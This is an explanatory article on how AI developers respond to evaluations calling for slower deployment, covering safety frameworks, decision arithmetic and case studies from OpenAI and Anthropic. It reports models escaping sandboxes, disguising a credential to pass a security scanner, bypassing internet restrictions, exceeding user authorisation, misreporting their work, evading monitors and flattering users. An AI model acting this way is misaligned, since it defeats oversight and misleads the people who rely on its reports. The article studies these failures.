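# How organisations respond to evaluation results that call for slower AI deployment

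## What it means for an evaluation to call for slower deployment

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) test their systems before putting them to use, and some results are reasons to wait. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. Deployment means putting the system to use, either externally, with customers or the public, or internally, with the developer's own staff and research. The highest-stakes evaluations take place at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Hospitals and public agencies face a similar choice about whether to wait when they test systems built by others.

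An evaluation calls for slower deployment when its result, judged against a standard of acceptable risk, supports postponing the release, narrowing it, or adding safeguards first. That judgement is open to dispute because the result may be wrong, people may interpret it differently, and the standard may suit the company better than it suits everyone else.

### What developers test, and who does the testing

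Evaluations for dangerous capabilities test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks, or automate AI research. These are the most common concerns in the twelve developers' policies compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research group that also tests models. Some tests are scored sets of questions. Others, such as "uplift studies", are closer to clinical trials. One group of people attempts a task with the model's help, another attempts it without, and the difference between their results measures how much the model helps.

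The likelihood of harm depends on how a model tends to behave as well as what it can do. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, distinguishes a model's capabilities from its propensities, meaning how often and in what circumstances it uses them. For example, a model might be able to deceive its supervisors but rarely do so. Propensities are hard to test because models increasingly recognise test conditions and behave differently in them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

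Evaluations also test safeguards, including misuse filters, monitoring, access limits and security. Testers do this by attacking them, which is called red-teaming. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reviewed developers' own figures on prompt injection, in which an attacker writes inputs designed to get round a model's protections. Attackers who had ten tries succeeded about half the time, though the rate had been falling.

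The developer's own staff do much of the evaluation because they have the model first and know it best. Outside evaluators, such as research groups and government institutes, do some of it. In 2026 a member of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Outsiders often have less access and less time, and a red team that finds nothing may not have looked in the right place. Song and colleagues describe an ideal arrangement in which the evaluator cannot access the model's parameters, which protects the developer's property, and the developer cannot find out which tests the evaluator runs, which stops it from preparing the model for them.

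### From a score to a demand for action

A score of 60% on a virology exam requires action only once someone has decided what should follow from that score. Frontier developers make that decision in a safety framework, a published policy on which risks they test for and what they will do about the results. These frameworks centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. For example, if a model can meaningfully help novices create and use a biological weapon, then the developer must tighten security, control access and monitor use in real time.

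xAI adopted a threshold for biology and chemistry that allowed deployment only if the model answered fewer than one in twenty restricted queries. Few thresholds are this precise. Most are written in words, so somebody has to judge whether a set of scores amounts to "meaningful help". In December 2025, METR found that of twelve policies, nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development.

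Capability can be the trigger for slower deployment, even though the real concern is harm, because the risk of harm is hard to estimate. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compare this practice with older industries, where regulators often set limits on risk directly. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody can estimate AI risks with anything like that confidence, because there are few past accidents to learn from. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company or regulator first decide how much risk is acceptable, then trace the paths from a model's abilities to the harm, and then find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would pass the limit. That level becomes the trigger. They also recommend setting the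 limit before the results arrive, since a company with a finished model has strong incentives to find its risk acceptable.

An evaluation can call for slower deployment even if the model has not clearly crossed a risk threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added stronger safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create biological weapons. An inconclusive test is a reason to slow down if the burden of proof is on the developer to show that the model is safe, but the launch can proceed if the safety team must show that it is dangerous.

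### What an organisation can do with the result

The choice is wider than stop or go:

- Delay the release while staff run more tests or fix what they found.
- Cancel the release. Meta, for example, committed to withhold any model that stays at its "high" risk level.
- Release the model to selected users first, typically people who defend computer networks or otherwise need a head start. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives the condition for this to work: the defenders must have their protection running before attackers obtain an equivalent model elsewhere, and also before the general release.
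- Add safeguards and then release, perhaps on the original date.
- Limit internal use. Staff and automated research systems can misuse a model, or lose control of it, before any customer sees it. OpenAI put a compulsory evaluation of behaviour ahead of wider internal use of its Astra model.
- Pause training. This answers dangers that exist before any release, such as thieves copying a model that the company cannot yet secure. A promise to stop training or deployment if the required safeguards are not ready is a pause commitment.
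- Go ahead, and give reasons. The usual one is that the marginal risk is small, meaning that the model adds little to the risk rival models already pose.

Organisations often combine several of these, and some are easier to reverse than others. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it the next day. Once the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it produces its outputs, anyone can keep a copy for good.

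### Five steps from result to action

Five steps lead from a dangerous ability to a slower launch: measuring the ability, interpreting the result, reporting it, deciding to slow the launch, and holding to that decision. A failure at any step is enough to leave the launch date unchanged.

Measurement fails when the tests are too weak to detect the danger. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models this mathematically. If the detection rate drops to 0.1 for the more advanced dangers, perhaps because evaluators lacked the resources to build new tests, the chance of missing the crossing of the danger threshold altogether is 40% in the worse of the paper's two scenarios and about 10% in the better one.

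Interpreting an evaluation means using a score to draw a conclusion about the world. This goes wrong when the test is much easier or harder than the real task, or when nobody has worked out how the score relates to the threshold. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) treats establishing that relation as a minimum requirement and argues for tailoring the scoring to the final decision, since otherwise the evaluation may produce nothing anyone can act on.

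Next, the finding has to reach a person with the power to act on it. Song and colleagues point out that the danger from a worrying behaviour depends partly on whether the company has a process for raising it with senior leadership. People far removed from the testing may then make the decision. Under the OpenAI policy in METR's comparison, an internal safety group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to deploy and which remaining risks to accept.

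Sticking to a decision to delay deployment is the step outsiders see least. A company that decides to wait for better safeguards may reconsider if a rival launches first. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outside checks on whether developers follow their own frameworks remain limited, and no standard external audit exists.

A company may release a risky model because its tests missed the danger or because its chief executive overruled an accurate warning. These failures look the same to outsiders, but their remedies have little in common. Better tests help only with the first, while the second requires a chief executive with the courage to act on the warning.

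### When a delay is worth its cost

Waiting has a price, so even an accurate warning leaves a question open. The basic test for a delay is

$$\Delta p \times H > B + R$$

where $\Delta p$ is the fall in the probability of harm that the delay brings about, $H$ is the size of the harm, $B$ is the value lost by postponing the benefits, and $R$ is the ground lost to rivals. What counts is the *fall* in probability. If the company does nothing useful with the extra month, and nobody else does either, $\Delta p$ is close to zero and the delay is a waste, however dangerous the model.

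Suppose a month of work on safeguards would cut the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2% to 1%, reducing the expected loss by $100 million. The delay would cost the company $40 million in postponed profit and $20 million in lost business from customers who leave for a rival. The expected saving is greater than the $60 million cost, so the company should wait.

That is true only if the company would pay for the whole accident, and it probably wouldn't. Many of the potential harms fall on third parties, and victims may struggle to trace them to a particular design choice. Commey writes a private laboratory's aim as its profit minus $\chi$ times the expected harm, where $\chi$ is the share of the harm that the laboratory takes into account. If $\chi$ is one fifth, waiting the month saves the company $20 million and still costs it $60 million, so the sensible commercial decision is to launch.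 In this example, the company waits only if $\chi$ is above 0.6.

The calculation for society is different again. Delay would avoid the full $100 million of expected harm, but users would lose, say, $50 million by waiting, on top of the company's $40 million of postponed profit. The $20 million in departing customers mostly drops out because the rival gains what the company loses. Delay therefore avoids $100 million of harm at a cost of about $90 million, so society should narrowly prefer it. If users would lose $100 million, however, society should prefer the launch. Including everyone affected does not always favour delay, because the company's accounts can omit people who would benefit from the model, such as those helped by faster medical research, as well as people it would harm.

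People probably disagree most about $\Delta p$, because it depends on what everyone else is doing. Withholding a model slows down only those who cannot get something similar elsewhere. In Commey's baseline, which uses assumed values, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and ordinary defenders take about 1.43 years. After one year, the chance of still lacking a substitute is $e^{-0.95}$, or 39%, for an attacker and $e^{-0.70}$, or 50%, for a defender. Under these assumptions, the restriction is holding back a larger share of ordinary defenders than of sophisticated attackers. It may still be right, since casual wrongdoers often have no other way to get the ability and would gain all of it from a public release.

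Koessler and colleagues warn that if each company measures its marginal risk against the models it expects its rivals to release, each may behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will.

Another objection is that multiplying probability by harm treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of ten thousand deaths as equal to ten certain deaths, which some regulators refuse to do. The Dutch nuclear limit becomes a hundred times stricter when an accident would kill ten times as many people. A common British standard requires operators to keep reducing any risk above a certain level until the cost of doing more is "grossly disproportionate" to the gain, which is stricter than a plain comparison of costs and benefits. Either rule would justify some delays that fail the basic test.

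### Why an alarm can leave two managers disagreeing

Suppose that, before any testing, a manager thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model is dangerous. The test flags 80% of dangerous models, but also 20% of safe ones. If it flags this model, how likely is the model to be dangerous?

Picture 1,000 such models. Fifty are dangerous, and the test flags 40 of them. The other 950 are safe, and the test flags 190 of those. That makes 230 alarms, 40 of them real:

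$$\frac{0.80 \times 0.05}{0.80 \times 0.05 + 0.20 \times 0.95} = \frac{40}{230} \approx 17\%$$

The alarm has more than tripled the probability that the model is unsafe, but the model is still probably safe. A clean result would have lowered that probability to 10 in 770, about 1.3%. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) discusses the same "base-rate trap" in searches for a few targets in a large population, where a flag loses its value as false alarms begin to outnumber true ones.

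What to do at 17% depends on the price of each mistake. The standard rule, which *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) applies to approvals in factories, is to approve if the probability of failure is no higher than

$$\frac{c_{FR}}{c_{FA} + c_{FR}}$$

where $c_{FA}$ is the cost of accepting something bad and $c_{FR}$ the cost of rejecting something good. One manager thinks that releasing a dangerous model would be three times as costly as holding back a safe one. Her limit is 1 in 4, or 25%, and she launches. Her colleague thinks it would be ten times as costly. His limit is 1 in 11, about 9%, and he waits. Neither has made a mistake in arithmetic or ignored the evidence.

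The decision after an alarm switches from launching to holding back at a ratio of 4.75. Anyone below that ratio, like the first manager, would launch whatever the test result. Anyone above 76 would hold the model back even after a clean result. The way decision-makers weigh the two errors can therefore be enough to prevent an honestly run evaluation from slowing deployment.

They might also disagree about the starting figure. A manager who started at 20% would be at 50% after the same alarm, and with so few past accidents, there is little evidence about which starting figure is right. The test's error rates are uncertain too.

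A short delay for a second test can sometimes resolve the disagreement. If that test has the same error rates, another alarm raises the chance to about 46%, and both managers hold the model back. A clean result returns it to 5%, and both launch. This works only if the second test's errors are independent of the first's. Running the same questions again would mostly repeat the same errors.

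## Releases that went ahead despite a warning

In April 2025 OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, even though some of its own testers felt uneasy about it. The test scores and a user trial had looked good. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. The best record of the decision is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the launch.

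### The GPT-4o update

The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked good alone. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the model learned to give answers that people would rate highly. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

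Before a launch, experienced OpenAI staff spend time talking to the new model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some reported that this one "felt" slightly off. They worried mainly about its tone and style, and nobody named sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk for a while. The scored tests generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions, and they seemed to like it. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Its safety tests could block a launch but dealt mostly with malicious users, and it used its tests for deception and similar faults more to track progress than to block launches. The company does not say in its account who made the final decision.

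The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then judged it partly by the same measure. A model that had learned to flatter users would therefore do well in the trial. The testers' unease was a more independent check. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was following the automated tests and the user trial over the testers' concerns.

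Even a modest chance that the testers were right justified another week of testing. A short delay would have done little harm because users already had a working model, while a mistake would reach the 500 million people who used the service each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. OpenAI did have some reason to go ahead. The complaint was vague, and the company had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If testers feel uneasy about most updates, their unease is weak evidence of a problem, and OpenAI has not published how often they do.

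OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours. OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and changed its rules so that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality can block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement and the user trial looks good. The rule still depends on managers taking that judgement seriously. The company also promised sycophancy tests, a trial phase with volunteers for some models, and a list of known limitations with each update.

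### Two Claude releases in 2026

Anthropic's releases in 2026 followed warnings of a different kind, which the company addressed with safeguards or judged too minor to stop a launch. In April it kept its Claude Mythos model from the public because, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Mythos*, the model would have given attackers ways into nearly all the world's software. By mid-July Anthropic had released a successor, Claude Fable 5, to everyone. IFLScience's *Anthropic has publicly released a version of the Mythos AI* quotes the company's warning that people could use the model to cause serious damage if it had no safeguards. Anthropic therefore passed queries on some topics to a weaker model. In a summary of its tests, it reported that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

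The same tests also showed that the model responded worse than its predecessors in some respects when users talked about suicide and self-harm, and that there was room for improvement on child safety. Anthropic dealt with this mostly by changing the system prompt of its own chat app, and went ahead with the release. That fix was quick, but it didn't cover products other companies build on the model, because those companies write their own system prompts.

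The next warning came on 14 August, when Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning a model acting against its makers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". Claude models had gained access to real outside computer systems during security tests. Anthropic then released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any Anthropic model until then. In the company's favour, the incidents happened under conditions unlike those of a public release. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a faulty set-up had left the models connected to the internet, although their instructions described a simulation without internet access. The models also lacked the safeguards included in the released versions.

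Anthropic's decisions depended on how much a safeguard could be trusted and whether a "low" risk was low enough. Anthropic did not report that either model had crossed a written limit. These decisions are harder to judge by their outcomes than OpenAI's. The sycophancy of OpenAI's model annoyed people within a weekend, but a release with a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe will almost always look fine afterwards, even if it was unwise.

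In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to an outside system during a test. Anthropic discovered this only in August, long after releasing the finished model, so it did not overrule the warning.

### Anthropic's argument against a pause

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August and covering the period to 15 July, gives the company's reasons for carrying on. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Anthropic held that its most capable models required no pause if it followed the safeguards in the report. OpenAI paused some of its work four days later.

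Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds: the kind it knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour widely, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. The total risk is then

$$\text{risk} = \sum_{k=1}^{3} p_k \times h_k \times u_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that misalignment of kind $k$ occurs, $h_k$ is the expected harm if it does, and $u_k$ is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic argues that each product is small. The known faults do little harm, widespread faults would probably have shown up in testing, and the models are bad at hiding their plans from the monitors that read their reasoning.

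On this view, a pause is useful only if it gives staff time to lower one of the three factors. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a fault that would cause $10 billion of harm. If safeguards let 5% of the harm through, the expected loss is $5 million, which is the most a pause can save. If they let half through, the expected loss is $50 million, and the case for a pause is ten times as strong. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), accepts the formula but says that it is true by definition and that he does not know how anyone would measure its terms.

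Anthropic came closer to measuring another danger, that AI might speed up AI research beyond anyone's control. It gave its models problems that its staff had already solved and counted how often the models found the root cause. Model 2, which was unreleased but already in heavy use inside the company, found it 62.8% of the time, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%. But it also said it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

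In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the outside evaluator METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which is a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of automated research. So a company may misjudge whether its models have crossed its own threshold even when it is right that they are safe enough.

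Anthropic's argument is weakest where it depends on the safeguards being followed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop anyone getting help with biological weapons did not run on some contractors' conversations for eleven months. About 50,000 people took part in those conversations. Mowshowitz points to another lapse, in which an employee left agents working unmonitored on computers with access to very sensitive resources. Staff noticed only after an agent had deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident. Anthropic disclosed both failures itself and still rated the biological risk as low. But the true value of $u_k$ depends on how well the company runs its safeguards as well as how well it designs them.

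### Marginal risk, false alarms and delayed benefits

Anthropic assessed marginal risk as well as absolute risk. It argues that holding a model back protects few people if a rival launches an equal one, and may send customers to a company with weaker safeguards. It also argues that a careful leading company sets an example and has more influence on the law, and concludes that its continued development passes a cost-benefit test. Mowshowitz sees some merit in this reasoning but notes that Anthropic can hardly be objective.

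The marginal argument is stronger for a company that is catching up than for one in the lead. Anthropic acknowledged in the same report that other developers train their own models on its models' outputs, use Claude in their research and learn from ideas that leak out. Its success also attracts investment to the whole field. A leader's marginal risk therefore includes the dangerous models that others build sooner because of it.

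Another reason to go ahead is that some worries are false alarms, and a company that stops for every warning will often delay needlessly. In 2019, OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it did not know what people would do with it. The model turned out to be harmless, though Mowshowitz considers the worry reasonable given what OpenAI knew.

Delays can hurt patients as well as shareholders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Some benefits have already arrived. According to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), the World Health Organization's Africa office now writes its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day, and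 defenders have used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws.

These examples show the value of AI, but delaying one model deprives people only of its improvement over the model they already have. A limited release can still provide part of that improvement. When Anthropic kept Mythos from the public, it still gave the model to security firms so that they could repair important software.

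In an essay written a month after the risk report, Amodei argues for slowing down. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He thinks researchers can learn this from today's models, so an extra year or two would now allow real safety work. If he is right, going ahead was the better choice in 2023 but is now the worse one, even if nobody's values have changed.

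### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence for the false-alarm argument comes from biology, where inconclusive tests led three developers to add safeguards to their new models in 2025. That summer, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested how much such models help beginners in a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026).

The trial had 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, who were given 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Seventy-six were randomly assigned to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the misuse filters off. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, which together imitated the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether a participant completed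 all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

High scores on written biology tests apparently overstated what a beginner could do with these models in a laboratory. Safeguards cannot explain the result, because the filters were off. Withholding a mid-2025 model only to keep it from novices would probably have done little for safety.

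The trial still does not prove that the cautious thresholds were wrong. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. There were also signs of modest help. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with wide uncertainty. They supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks, and they warn against treating the result as a worst case for the strongest models.

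These figures neither rule out meaningful help nor prove danger, so the decision still depends on who bears the burden of proof.

Anthropic first deployed models with its stronger biological safeguards in May 2025, and the trial results came out in February 2026. A company cannot wait nine months for a trial before each release, so it has to set its thresholds on weaker evidence and accept some false alarms. That is a good reason for an uncertain biology result to trigger a filter before it triggers a halt. An unnecessary filter blocks some legitimate questions until the company relaxes it, while an unnecessary halt keeps everyone from using the model.

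### Warnings that left no record

These cases can't show how often companies override warnings. Two companies might each receive 20 warnings from their testers in a year. If one quietly postpones 18 launches and goes ahead with two, with both of those warnings in writing, and the other goes ahead with all 20 but has only two of the warnings in writing, an outsider who could read every document would find two overruled warnings at each company.

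The public record is even thinner, and what enters it depends partly on how a launch turns out. OpenAI described its testers' unease because the GPT-4o update failed in front of millions of people. If users had liked the update, the testers' remark that the model felt slightly off would probably never have become public. Overruled testers therefore look right more often than they are. Anthropic accounts for most of the 2026 examples here partly because it publishes so much about its own mistakes, and a company that published nothing would appear to have a clean record.

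Some warnings are never written down. A tester may raise a doubt in a meeting and drop it when a manager frowns, or keep quiet because the launch date looks fixed. Measuring how often companies release a system despite a warning would require a log of every concern, written before the launch, along with what the company did about it. Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access much like an employee's, and they could keep such a log.

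## Releases and training runs that were delayed or cancelled

Anthropic responded to two warnings about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and neither delayed the model's release for long. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had tested an early version and advised against releasing it because it deceived people too readily when deception served its goals. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version.

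The other warning came from the inconclusive weapons tests that led Anthropic to add stronger safeguards. NBC New York's *Anthropic adds Claude 4 security measures to limit risk* reports that these controls, which the company calls AI Safety Level 3, also cover chemical, radiological and nuclear misuse. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying its modelling suggested that a user might be able to make something like the COVID virus. The article also criticises the company for dropping an earlier promise to define the next level of safeguards first. Anthropic's precaution changed the terms of the release more than its date. In 2026 both companies also began to stop work.

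### A model that kept trying

OpenAI paused its staff's access to a model after finding a problem that its tests had missed. The model could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when a limited group of staff used the model under monitoring, it often looked for ways round restrictions that had made earlier models give up. In one case, it was told to post some results only on the company's internal chat, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment that confined it, and then posted them on a public website. In another, it disguised a login credential to get past a security scanner and told the user it was doing so.

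OpenAI turned these failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions, and built a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. When staff replayed some of the earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor, including a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to stop on its machine if it hadn't timed out.

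OpenAI disclosed this on 20 July 2026 but did not say how long the pause had lasted. Limited access had resumed several weeks earlier, so the pause ended before the much more public failure that month.

### Hugging Face and Astra

On 21 July OpenAI announced that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were running without their usual safeguards and had escaped from a sandbox. OpenAI immediately paused model use in its research clusters for any work that could run code or reach the internet. It soon restored more limited use and reviewed the remaining work case by case.

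On 7 August, after tests of its next model, Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its safety framework. Astra had played no part in the breach. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

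OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's framework required it to slow development until the right safeguards were ready. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company needed a little longer, "but hopefully not too long" (Fiegerman, *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model because of cyber risk. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos from the public for that reason in April, so what was new was mostly that OpenAI also slowed development.

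OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for the latest models the company intended to release. At the time, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many other jobs were waiting for more secure environments.

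OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" but gave a figure only for the cost of monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, not to the company's whole computing budget. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, a spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost directly to customers.

OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, so the August alarm had been correct. The model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI nonetheless considered the new safeguards sufficient. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the tests on the finished model, is dated 3 September, 27 days after the first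 announcement.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran tests designed to lure models into attacking the surrounding security systems instead of solving their task. Sol, tested without its production safeguards, attacked them in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. These are large improvements over an older model, but measuring the effect of the delay would require comparing Astra's early August and September versions.

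The UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6.1 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

OpenAI also had money at stake. Fortune (2026) reported that the company regards sales of AI for defending computer systems as a critical source of revenue, and Astra was its strongest product for that market. OpenAI launched the model but at first let only a small group of testers use its most advanced cyber abilities.

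### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training, which should have had no access to the live internet, found a gap in the company's network restrictions and used it to query a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Under the procedure OpenAI had published in August, staff had 30 minutes to show that a serious alert was false or pause the activity.

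OpenAI then extended the halt to all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It promised not to resume until it had confirmed that it had closed the gap and had attacked its own systems to look for other gaps. It also gave up training the model involved.

OpenAI's testing agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service that still gave models limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. So the pause reduced a real risk. The company's earlier safety argument had assumed that models in training could not reach the internet, and this was wrong in more than one place.

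Training restarted on 1 October without internet access, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI later built a central system called Control Room that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, which should prevent another slow stop, provided someone gives the order. The Insider, a Russian-language news site, reported that if Control Room fails, it blocks every request until staff restore it.

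### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

During that pause, on 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the October launch of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had failed because it went beyond what the user had authorised without asking, and because it gave inaccurate accounts of what it had and hadn't done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it was more deceptive than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

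Both faults may be connected to an improvement in GPT-6.1, which had become more persistent. Developers want a model to finish hard tasks and complain of "laziness" when it takes shortcuts, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) explains. A few months earlier, persistence had also led OpenAI's long-running model to leave its sandbox.

OpenAI announced the decision on the eve of its annual conference for software developers, which left it without a new flagship model for the event. Customers still had GPT-6 Astra, and a better model followed soon. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, between two and seven weeks after the planned launch, depending on the intended day in October.

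By then OpenAI had changed its procedures. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a given use. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. OpenAI also required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

It is less clear how much the model itself had changed. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the system card, which reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to omit obstacles it knew about when reporting its work, which is close to one of the two faults that stopped GPT-6.1. It was also better at evading monitors in some tests. Mowshowitz thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because models increasingly recognise tests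 and the tasks are getting harder to control.

GPT-6.2 may still report its work more honestly than GPT-6.1 did, but a comparison with GPT-6 cannot show whether it does. OpenAI may therefore have accepted a fault in November that it had rejected in September.

### Three decisions at Anthropic

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had slowed down as well. Some reports ran several decisions together. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), for example, described a six-week delay to one model's public release and its use by staff. The passages it quotes from Amodei describe separate decisions, and Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* keeps them apart:

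- Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, pushing back some launches, because its misuse filters were not good enough for more capable models.
- It delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model and limited its use while staff continued testing and strengthened monitoring.
- It moved the pretraining of its next model, the initial and most general stage of training, from November to January.

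The six-week delay applies only to pretraining. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it. Nor can it have been a response to tests of the model, which does not yet exist. Smaller research projects continued. Despite the pause on general releases, the autumn still included new models, since Anthropic had announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

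Anthropic was using the six weeks to move more than 100 additional employees to safety and security and to set up restricted computing clusters that would make its models harder to steal, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It had already fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei says the delay will continue if the results do not satisfy him by January.

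He considers six weeks substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is nearly a quarter of a six-month lead. The time lost could be less than six weeks if the security work would have interrupted training anyway.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors did not seem to mind the delay, but one day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence of what it will cost.

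### The cases compared

| Case | Trigger | Length | Known cost | What ended it, or would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
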